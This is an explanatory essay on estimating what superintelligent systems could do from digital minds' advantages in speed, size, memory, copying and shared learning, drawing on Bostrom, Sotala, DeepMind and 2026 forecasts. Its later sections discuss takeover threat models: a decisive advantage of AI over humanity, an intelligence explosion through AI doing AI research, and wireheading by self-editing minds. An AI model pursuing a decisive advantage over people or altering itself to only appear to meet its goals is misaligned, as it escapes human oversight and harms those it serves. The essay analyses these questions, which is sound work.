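# Reasoning about what superintelligent systems could do from the advantages of digital minds

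## Why superintelligence is hard to picture, and what a list of advantages can show

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writers on the subject assume it would be a digital mind, meaning any system, conscious or not, that thinks by running on computers. This could be a trained AI model or an emulation of a brain (a software copy detailed enough to think as the original does). Nobody has a superintelligence to study, so people try to work out what one could do by listing the ways a mind on a computer could differ from a brain, such as speed, size, memory and ease of copying, and considering what each difference would allow.

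The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known list of digital minds' advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. Bostrom thought it "difficult, perhaps impossible" for people to form an intuitive sense of what a superintelligence could do, but he thought its advantages could give them "an inkling of the space of possibilities". Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about how much more than that his ten advantages can show.

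### Where intuition goes wrong

Everyone's sense of "smart" comes from dealing with people. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says this produces a scale that runs from the "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top. On the scale he prefers, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein sit close together near the left end, and the line continues to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps a few small genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both.

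The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Both men can be right, because they seem to have different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky's line measures distance between brain designs. On a line that measured contributions to physics, Einstein would be far from almost everybody. If anything, Hofstadter's version strengthens the wider worry, because it implies that a tiny difference in design can produce an enormous difference in results. The drawing removes one reason for thinking that the space to the right of Einstein is empty, but neither version proves that anything will ever occupy it.

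When people imagine a superintelligence, they also fill the gaps with their own assumptions, and can end up picturing something less resourceful than themselves. To show how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little data, Yudkowsky wrote about a civilization of thousands of Einsteins thinking for decades. He expected that if he had written about a superintelligence looking through a webcam instead, readers would have asked how it could know how to interpret a flat picture. They would have assumed it didn't know because nobody had told it, even though they could probably have thought of ways to work it out.

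People project human motives onto superintelligence as easily as they project human limits. Humans fear death, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, remarks while speculating about societies of digital minds that a program may lose almost nothing by "dying" if someone can restore it from a perfect backup. Enthusiasts also project their own ideas onto superintelligence. Yudkowsky warns that when you imagine what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking", and he admits that his own picture of the far end of the scale came from science fiction, which is not evidence.

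Large speedups are also hard to picture. Nobody has a colleague who thinks even ten times faster than they do, so people have no experience to help them imagine factors of a thousand or a million. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes, quotes examples Bostrom gave to help. A brain emulation running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Four hours multiplied by 10,000 is about four and a half years without sleep, and eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years. Most people can do this multiplication and still not feel that the second emulation is a hundred times faster than the first.

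The last failure is the hardest to correct, because people cannot see the solutions they would miss. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how someone in the 11th century would try to cool a house. That person would understand running cold river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because seeing why it works takes facts that nobody had then. If they listed every way to cool a house, the list would feel complete to them even though it left out air conditioning. The problem disappears only in tiny, closed domains such as tic-tac-toe, where a human who knows the basic strategies can force a draw against any opponent because there is nothing more to know about the game.

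### What a weaker mind can predict about a stronger one

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem when he tried to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence. He would have had to think the character's thoughts himself in order to write them. The editor John Campbell turned down his attempt with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

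Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a weak player could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position, that player could make the same moves and play as well as Deep Blue. So a weak player cannot predict Deep Blue's exact moves, but can still predict with great confidence that it will win.

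You can be sure that Deep Blue will beat you at chess and still be unsure of every move it will make. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your expectations about each move are the same for both opponents, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The difference shows when a move surprises you. Deep Blue has probably found something better than anything you saw, while RandomBlue has probably picked a blunder by chance.

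Vinge's problem is that people can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but they can still be confident about outcomes, and sometimes about means. In Arbital's example, an engineer who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for.

But chess is an easy case. The weak player knows what counts as winning, that Deep Blue is trying to win, and that an even starting position is winnable against an opponent this weak. If Deep Blue started without its queen against a grandmaster, we could no longer be confident that it would win. Outside chess, people often disagree about whether the goal is achievable. Genewein and colleagues caution that even an AI far beyond human level might not be able to cure aging, upload human brains or build Dyson spheres (structures that would capture most of a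 star's light), and nobody knows how many steps these would take if they are possible.

### How recent forecasts have fared

There is some evidence that people tend to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

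Some of the misses were large:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
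| AI solves an open mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years |

The record is mixed. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress through 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%.

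Little of Todd's account of his own errors concerns imagination. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his numbers halfway between that trend and the older one. He also misjudged growth by constant multiples. When scores are low and doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as closer to a rise from 10% to 12%. This was a mild form of the same trouble with large factors, and he had corrected it by the end of 2025.

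These results test only forecasts of progress over a year and a half, on measures such as exam scores and revenue. Someone could predict next year's scores perfectly and still have a very poor idea of a mind far above their own. Todd's results are a reason to distrust the feeling that a development is too big to happen so soon, but they don't support any particular claim about what superintelligence would be like.

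### Faster, more numerous, or better

Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could be smarter than humans, which Sotala summarizes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as humans are smarter than animals that can't be trained to do what humans do.

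A company can do far more work than one person without a comparable gain in speed or quality of thought. A large firm can design every part of a smartphone, which no single person could do, because the job splits into pieces that individuals can handle. But *Are corporations superintelligent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no amount of hiring would let a firm program an operating system in one minute. For quality, the essay uses the example of general relativity, arguing that ten thousand average physicists working together would not equal one Einstein.

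Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compares speed and numbers on a simpler task, finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one would. Grace suspects that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group on any task, because it doesn't have to divide the work or communicate between members. The obvious exception is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, though she replies that one fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

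Bostrom thought that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but could eventually do the same things, because any of them could build the others. That may well be true, but it leaves open how long this would take, so it does not help anyone who wants to know what a system could do this year.

Authors also differ on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish in a tenth of the time or less. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of work, so a single expert-level mind would have to run at about 100,000 times human speed to do as much in one year. A mind at 1,000 times human speed would be astonishing but would still fall far short of this definition, so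 it matters which definition an author uses.

### From a hardware difference to an ability

The reasoning behind a list of advantages comes down to five steps.

1. Take a mind of roughly human ability that runs on a computer.
2. Name a biological constraint that holds brains back and that computers do not share.
3. Measure how far hardware relaxes it.
4. Ask which abilities depend on it.
5. Check what else would then hold the mind back.

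Signal speed limits how much machinery can work together as a single mind, and Bostrom gives numbers for this limit. Nerve fibers carry signals at 120 meters per second at most. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has 5 milliseconds each way, in which it covers at most 60 centimeters. A sphere 60 centimeters across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic meters, so no biological brain that meets the requirement can be bigger than that. Optical signals travel at close to the speed of light, and Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet, which is eighteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger in volume.

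A human brain takes up about 1.3 liters, roughly eighty times less than the 0.11 cubic meters that its signal speed would allow. Signal speed is therefore not what keeps the brain small, at least at this response time. Bostrom names the size of the skull and the energy supply as the most obvious limits. A computer escapes those too, but it would face other limits, such as power and cooling. The eighteen orders of magnitude describe how large the machine could be, and the calculation does not estimate how much better it would think.

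Some advantages of digital minds, such as a larger working memory, can't be expressed as a ratio to human ability. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, and a computer could surely hold more. But Bostrom warns that comparing human working memory with a computer's RAM would be misleading, because a chunk is not a fixed number of bits. He still expects larger working memories to matter, perhaps by letting a mind see at a glance relationships that humans have to work through step by step.

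For speed, the check on what else binds has an exact form. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the argument in 1967, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. Let p be the share of a job's original duration that goes to the part you can accelerate, and let s be the factor by which you accelerate it. Then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A research project might take 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for cell cultures to grow. If the thinking ran 1,000 times faster, it would take about two hours, but the wait would still take 10 days, so the whole project would run about 9.9 times faster. Even if the thinking ran a million times faster, the overall speed-up would be just under 10, the limit set by the 10-day wait. Shortening the wait would help far more. If thinking made up 99% of the project, running it 1,000 times faster would make the whole project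 about 91 times faster.

The same formula also applies to copies, with s as the number of copies and p as the share of the work they can divide among themselves. If 90% of a job is divisible, a thousand copies can finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and adding another million hardly helps.

John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, whereas people who get more computing power usually take on bigger jobs. The objection also applies to digital minds, because a very fast mind might choose work that involves little waiting, or redesign the project to need fewer cultures. That would change p, sometimes by a lot, and the formula would then apply to the new value. So anyone who quotes a large s should also estimate p, and most of the practical disagreement is about p.

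### Floors and ceilings

A list of advantages can at best show that some level of ability is reachable, and only under stated assumptions. That level is a floor rather than a ceiling, because the list can't show that nothing could exceed it.

Exploratory engineering is the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's name for an old practice in engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes it as a way to assess the lower bounds of what future technology could do. Engineers work out what known physical law would allow someone to build with tools that nobody has yet. Muehlhauser and Hibbard's *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Richard Feynman, who argued in 1959 that physics permits writing the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 scientists in Israel fitted the Hebrew Bible into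 an even smaller area. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adds the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He calculated in 1903 that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds that space travel requires, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it picked successes and that a full list of such attempts might look much worse.

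Minds differ from these cases because nobody has an equation that relates the speed of a processor to the quality of an idea, as Tsiolkovsky's equation relates the speed of a rocket's exhaust to the speed of the rocket. Sotala wanted to start from a precise theory of how a system acquires cognitive abilities, but he found that AI research did not have one, so he turned to studies of human experts.

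To reason about a mind we can't picture, we can start with a human mind and change only what hardware clearly changes. Epoch AI imagines a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If you could show that they would build some technology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could surely build it too. You would not need to know how the smarter ones think, which answers the objection that guessing what a superintelligence would do is like a chess beginner guessing a grandmaster's moves. Sotala reasons in the same way about expertise. He sets aside the possibility that AI systems might form better models of the world than human experts do, because he wants to show only that roughly human-like models would be enough for superhuman capability.

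This is a sound way to argue, but the lower bound depends on several assumptions. Somebody has to build the human-level mind first, and it has to match people on everything the task requires, because one missing skill can stall the whole project. There also has to be enough hardware for a billion copies. The step up to smarter AIs assumes that there would still be a billion of them, but Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems might need much more computing power. The same machines would then run fewer of them, and "surely" would have to be weakened to "probably, if the gain in ability outweighs the loss in numbers".

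A list of advantages cannot set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. It contains only the advantages that people have thought of, just as the 11th-century householder could not list the air conditioner, and it holds the rest of the mind at human level. Upper limits have to come from physics and logic. Genewein and colleagues describe one theoretical upper bound, an idealized agent called AIXI that performs as well as any agent can when averaged over all computable tasks. Computers can only approximate AIXI, and the bound does not show how close real machines could come to it. Arguments from the limits of prediction have a similar weakness. Sotala grants that the world is too chaotic for anyone to forecast far ahead, but replies that this does not show that humans are anywhere near the limit.

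Epoch AI suggests estimating how long superintelligent systems would take to develop one specific technology, rather than asking what they could do in general. The estimate would specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control. The group knew of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labor and found that it could double in size in weeks. If such an estimate shows that a billion tireless experts could not build the technology in time, anyone who still expects a superintelligence to build it has to name the further ability that would make it possible.

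## The view that the advantages of digital minds leave vast room above human ability

People who expect a great deal from superintelligence identify abilities that even a billion human experts would lack, mostly by comparing brains with computers. They think that evolution made people about as clever as it could with a small skull and limited food, and that engineers face neither limit. *Plenty of room above us*, a list of machine advantages by Luke Muehlhauser, cites Vernor Vinge's view that computers will probably be only briefly as smart as humans before surpassing them.

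According to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 5*, nobody knows how smart a biological or synthetic mind could be, but we can still be confident that synthetic minds could be much smarter than biological ones. His main grounds for that confidence are ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software.

### Five advantages in hardware

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about 2 billion cycles. This ten-million-fold difference is Bostrom's best-known figure, and it appears in the passage that AI Impacts reprints. Because neurons are so slow, the brain can fit little more than a hundred steps in a row into a second, and it makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. Many of the most useful algorithms can't run that way, because each step needs the result of the one before. Bostrom therefore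 expects the gain to go beyond faster thinking. He thinks a mind that combined the brain's kind of pattern recognition with fast step-by-step computing could do many tasks far more efficiently. A chatbot that writes and runs a small program partway through an answer is an early and rather clumsy version of this.

It may take many processor cycles to do the work of one firing neuron, so cycling ten million times faster than neurons fire doesn't mean thinking ten million times faster. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow a thousand operations for each firing and still arrive at 10,000 times human speed.

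Faster internal signals would let a mind grow much larger while its parts still worked as a unit.

A digital mind could also have more parts than a human brain, which has a little under 100 billion neurons and is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. The skull and the energy supply limit the brain's size, and Bostrom suspects that cooling and development time would too. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and its owners can connect it to more machines elsewhere.

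Bostrom expects digital minds to have a larger long-term memory as well as a larger working memory. He cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits (125 megabytes), roughly a hundredth of what a cheap phone held when he wrote. But he isn't sure that people ever fill their memories, because they take in information so slowly. If they don't, extra storage would mainly help a mind that could also read much faster, as language models can. Genewein and colleagues note that current models take in several books in seconds and have memorized large parts of the internet.

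Bostrom's last hardware entry groups several advantages. Transistors are more reliable than neurons, so a digital mind could use less of its hardware to guard against errors. It would not tire after a few hours or decline after a few decades. Its owners could attach millions of sensors, and perhaps rearrange the hardware to suit each task. None of this would make a single thought cleverer, but a scientist who could work on one problem for two centuries without a break would probably get further than one who retires at 70.

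### How far the signal-delay calculation goes

One entry comes with enough numbers to work through. Bostrom's limit of 0.11 cubic meters for a biological brain assumes that a message and its reply take no more than 10 milliseconds. His figure for an electronic system under the same condition is 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters. We can work backwards from that volume V to the signal speed he must have used:

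diameter = (6V/π)^(1/3) ≈ 1,050 kilometers

signal speed = 1,050 kilometers / 5 milliseconds ≈ 210,000 kilometers per second

That is about 0.7 times the speed of light in a vacuum, close to its speed in glass fiber. At the full speed of light, which is the figure in the accompanying text, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometers across, with nearly three times the volume. Either way, the machine would be larger than the dwarf planet Ceres.

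The biological figure is no more exact. Muehlhauser's list gives a nerve signal speed of 75 meters per second instead of 120, which reduces the largest possible brain to about 0.03 cubic meters, still about twenty times the volume of a human brain.

The gap of eighteen orders of magnitude comes from the difference in signal speed. In Bostrom's comparison, electronic signals travel about 1.75 million times faster than nerve signals, so they reach 1.75 million times farther in the same time. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they can span a volume about 5 × 10¹⁸ times larger.

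A designer could use fast signals to make a mind larger or faster, but would have to trade one against the other. Suppose a mind runs a million times faster than a human. Ten milliseconds of its subjective time would last 10 billionths of a second, and a signal could make the round trip in that time only if the machine were no more than about a meter across. Its volume would be about 0.6 cubic meters, roughly five times that of the largest biological brain whose signals can make the round trip in 10 milliseconds, so the speedup would use up nearly all of the eighteen-order-of-magnitude advantage in size. At 10,000 times human speed, the machine could be about 100 meters across, the size of a large building. Only a mind that reacted at roughly human speed could be as large as a dwarf planet. The hardware advantages therefore can't simply be multiplied together, because no mind could have all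 of them in full.

The calculation shows that signal delay would not force a digital mind to be as small as a brain, even if it ran thousands of times faster. But a larger mind would not necessarily be more capable. Sperm whales, as Bostrom points out, have brains about five times the size of ours, but they have not developed science or advanced technology.

### Five advantages in software

A programmer can change a digital mind, run it and see what happens. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, in which researchers could add neurons to one area of the cortex or make the existing ones more excitable. Doing this to a living brain would be extremely hard. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, imagines a mind that could make thousands or millions of copies of itself, alter each in a different way, test them over a long period and keep only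 the ones that improved. As evidence that better software can matter more than better hardware, he notes that performance on a standard production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. A factor of about 1,000 came from faster computers, and a factor of about 43,000 came from better algorithms.

Copying is probably the easiest advantage to appreciate. A child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker and starts out knowing nothing of what its parents learned. Sotala quotes a 2010 estimate that raising a child in the United States cost more than $200,000 over 18 years. Copying a digital mind would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware needed to run it, and the copy would have the original's skills from the start.

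Bostrom also expects copies to work together better than people do, because they could all have the same goal. Sotala explains this advantage using a 1965 argument by the economist Mancur Olson. Each member of a large group adds very little to a shared project and benefits whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Groups therefore spend a lot of effort getting people to contribute, which copies with no interests of their own would not need to do. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary on Sotala's paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wonders whether copies would cooperate so easily. He suggests that some self-interest might be a "good trick" that any very intelligent machine would acquire, and notes that even ant colonies do not cooperate perfectly.

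Digital minds might also share memories directly. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases regularly, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. Such sharing would require the minds to store knowledge in the same format. He does not expect it to work for the first brain emulations, or between every pair of AI systems.

The final advantage he lists is the chance to add new mental machinery. Vision takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels effortless while textbook geometry feels hard, because the brain has dedicated circuits for vision and has to do geometry with general-purpose thinking. A mind with dedicated circuits for engineering or business strategy might find those as easy as we find seeing. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would do this for computer programs. Just as people see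 a blue object as blue in yellow or red light, a codic cortex would see that two very different-looking programs for calculating the Fibonacci sequence do the same thing, without working through them line by line.

### What the other lists add and leave out

| Advantage | Bostrom | Sotala | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Components ten million times faster | More steps per second | Faster internal processing |
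| Size | More components, with faster signals between them | More work done in parallel | Counted as part of internal processing |
| Memory | Larger working and long-term memory | Larger memory | Larger working memory, and memorization of huge texts |
| Input and output | Millions of sensors | Faster and clearer communication | Faster input and output |
| Endurance | No fatigue or decay | No boredom or burnout | Backups, and moving to another computer |
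| Redesign | Easy editing, new modules and algorithms | Better algorithms, new modules, changed motivation | Not listed |
| Copying | Fast, accurate copies | Fast, cheap copies | Exact copies, including memories |
| Cooperation | Copies with a common goal | Copies without self-interest | Not listed |
| Shared learning | Exchange of memories and skills | Exchange of skills | Exchange of experience and training updates |
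| Freedom from human errors | Not listed | Fewer biases | Not listed |

Sotala's main addition is to treat human biases as a handicap. When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing. Someone asked how much a company will grow in five years may instead think of how fast it has grown so far. A digital mind might be able to rewrite such shortcuts. More intelligent people are less prone to some biases, including overconfidence, which suggests to Sotala that limited computing power in the brain causes part of the problem. He takes more seriously the possibility that people evolved to believe what wins them allies. If human reasoning leans toward popular or flattering theories, a mind without that bias could be "immensely more effective" at finding true ones.

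Sotala's suggestion that an AI might never have human biases has held up less well than the rest of his list. He wrote before large language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up its biases.

Sotala also thought digital minds could change their own motivations. People put off work, get bored and burn out. Someone running a brain emulation could save a copy of it when it was rested and keen, and return to that copy whenever the running one got tired. He thought this kind of editing was risky because a mind could alter itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals, which researchers call wireheading. For example, an emulation could remove its distress at the deaths of its friends by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. It might then not want to undo the change.

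Genewein and colleagues kept only six advantages because they all grow with computing power. Bostrom compared a neuron with a processor at one moment, while Genewein and colleagues describe a gap that widens every year as computers improve and brains stay the same. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better machines, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware improvements contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to about 11. They argue that extra computing power may bring diminishing returns, but brains can't grow this way at all. They left self-improvement off the list because they treat it separately, as one of four routes to superintelligence.

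### Which software advantages AI models have in 2026

Bostrom's software advantages were predictions when he made them. Large language models now provide something to check them against.

Language models can clearly be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and each running copy, or instance, adds a record of its conversation so far. Anyone with both can duplicate an instance halfway through a task, pause it for a year or restore it after a crash. Two exact copies may still answer the same question differently, because developers usually set models to choose words partly at random.

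Models also share learning while they train. Developers put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and give every copy different data. Each copy i calculates a gradient, gᵢ, which shows how its errors would change if the weights changed slightly. The system averages the gradients from all N copies and makes the same small change everywhere:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

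Here η sets the size of the step. After each step, every copy has learned a little from what all the others read, which no group of students can do. This is close to what Bostrom had in mind, except that the copies exchange small adjustments to their weights rather than specific memories.

Combining what copies have learned is harder when they train separately. Averaging gradients works because all the copies had the same weights when they calculated them. Copies that have trained apart for weeks have different weights, and the average of two good sets of weights may not be good. Developers sometimes get useful results from merging models that started from the same original. But if one copy spends a month learning chemistry and another learns Portuguese law, nobody has a reliable way to merge them into one model that knows each subject as well as the copy that studied it. Training one model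 on both sets of material is usually safer.

The largest gap between frontier models and human employees is learning on the job. An employee learns all day, but a model's weights are frozen once its developer releases it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. When a chatbot seems to remember you, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Further training could help, but it can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Keeping the weights frozen also helps safety testing, because testers examine the same model that people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that models which keep learning would undermine such testing.

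Some developers are closing the gap by retraining more often. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the software company Cursor turns people's interactions with its coding model into training data and produces a new version every five hours. That is not far from Bostrom's hourly synchronization, although the model improves generally rather than gaining a record of what each copy saw. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage method that first extracts general lessons from a model's work with users and then trains those lessons into its weights.

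However, models may not need to change their weights to learn a job. *The next paradigm*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, considers an employee who takes six months to become useful. A model that could hold six months of experience in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) might not need new weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts, more modestly, that the notes and summaries a model writes for its later instances will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Both could turn out to be right, but Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the clear limitations of today's models, along with very long texts and robust planning.

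Developers can edit these models by training a hundred variants and keeping the best, which is the sort of experiment Bostrom described. Sotala pictured a more demanding kind of editing, by a mind that understood its own design well enough to know which changes would be sensible, and could perhaps read its own design documents. Nobody understands the weights of a large model that well. Yudkowsky and Soares, as *Book Review* summarizes them, compare predicting a model's behavior from its weights to predicting a person's from their DNA. Someone with enough knowledge could do it in principle, but at present people can read off only a few simple facts.

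Models can improve their successors without understanding their own weights, because they can work on the code and experiments used to build those successors. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported in September that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. By "leading", the company meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That is already a large share of the work, although Claude is helping to build a new model rather than rewriting itself.

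### Where digital minds may be worse off

Comparisons of this kind can easily leave out the disadvantages of digital minds. Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that the brain's computing power still compared favorably with a computer's, though the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain. Genewein and colleagues name some lasting disadvantages. Analog computing, which uses smoothly varying physical quantities such as voltages instead of zeros and ones, could in principle use less energy than digital computing. A digital mind also has to convert signals between analog and digital form whenever it interacts with the physical world.

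Their most interesting example is that fast communication, one of the advantages of digital minds, could also be a disadvantage. Humans can think about far more than they can say, because speech and reading are slow. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, argues that this limit is good for us because it forces people to form rich models of the world and of each other, and to think in abstractions. A machine that can send and receive enormous amounts of data has less need to do this, so it might never learn to, or might form abstractions quite unlike ours.

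Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they don't know whether that is enough. Lawrence's argument looks weaker when applied to using ideas that people have already written down than to forming new ones, because new ideas have no human text to copy. If he is right, faster input and output would not be purely an advantage, although it comes first on the DeepMind list.

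Sharing experience also has limits. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. A recording of an expert poker player shows every bet and its result, but may not show what the player noticed or what would have happened after a different bet. A million instances could exchange all their recordings and still have to try some things themselves.

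### From the list to the conclusion

Bostrom's list starts from a comparison with apes, and it is the closest he comes to an argument that links hardware to ability. Set out in steps, it looks like this:

1. Small differences in brain size and wiring between humans and other apes had enormous consequences for what each could achieve.
2. Computers allow much larger changes in both the amount of computing and the way it is organized.
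3. Larger changes of this kind have larger consequences.
4. So the consequences of machine intelligence will probably be even more profound.

Humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, but a skeptic could say that much of the difference came from language and culture, which let people build on what others had learned. A human who grew up alone would not invent much. If a small change in the brain mattered so much because it made culture possible, a further change might not produce as large a gain.

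The claim about computers is the most secure part of the argument. Sotala quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that physics allows a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter to perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The highest figure Sotala gives for emulating a human brain is 10²⁵. Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's computer, but there is no physical reason for computing to stop at the level of a brain.

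The most doubtful claim is that larger changes have larger consequences. Evolution kept the changes to the human brain that worked, and most changes to a working mind would probably make it worse. So we can infer little from the size of a possible change until we know which changes help. Some evidence does support Bostrom. Sotala reports that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and infers that more parallel computing could make a mind more intelligent in general. That may be so, but these correlations cover a tiny range compared with the changes Bostrom has in mind.

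The ten advantages are also not independent of one another. Sotala points out that many of the advantages he lists, including new modules, freedom from bias, perfect cooperation and the exchange of skills, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, all of these advantages would be smaller. This seems a serious possibility, given that even developers barely understand today's models. Speed and copying do not depend on understanding in the same way, so they are the most reliable part of the case.

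A mind far better than ours at many things would not automatically be more powerful than us. Danaher calls the claim that AI would have overwhelming advantages over humans the Decisive Advantage Thesis, and he describes arguments that use it. One is the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Another is the argument that AI would doom humanity, which requires an AI to be both vastly more powerful than us and have goals that conflict with ours.

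Danaher thinks Sotala's advantages make a "reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but are "not quite enough in themselves". They also have to be advantages of the right kind. Good's argument depends on machines being better at AI research, and a million tireless copies of a mediocre AI researcher might not be better at it. The argument for doom depends on abilities that bring power over people and resources, and on separate evidence about goals, which a list of hardware and software differences can't supply. Danaher's objection still seems right, though the part about AI research is easier to test now than when he wrote. Claude does a share of Anthropic's research, which shows that models can do some of the work Good's argument requires, but people still supervise that work.

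Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI strongly superior to humans in only one or two respects, rather than across the full list, might have a decisive advantage. They point to the Spanish conquistadors, who overpowered whole societies with fairly small advantages in technology and planning, and with the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. Smallpox and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spanish, so the example exaggerates what cleverness can do alone. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, digital minds might have a decisive advantage without thinking better than people, as long as they were much faster and much more numerous.

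## The view that human-level minds, run fast and copied, would be enough

Bostrom's argument assumes that larger changes to a mind have larger consequences, which nobody has been able to check. A more cautious argument avoids this assumption. It starts with one mind of roughly human ability running on a computer and adds only speed and copies, the two advantages that don't require anyone to understand how the mind works. Its supporters think this would be enough to outdo any human organization, even if the quality of thought didn't improve.

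### From uploads to a "country of geniuses"

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if human-level AI proved so hard to design that computers matched the brain's power long before anyone could write the software. He expected people to copy the software already in human heads. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, researchers who knew how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbors could build a working model of the whole brain without knowing how it thinks. Hanson called such a brain emulation an upload, and it would be no cleverer than the person it came from.

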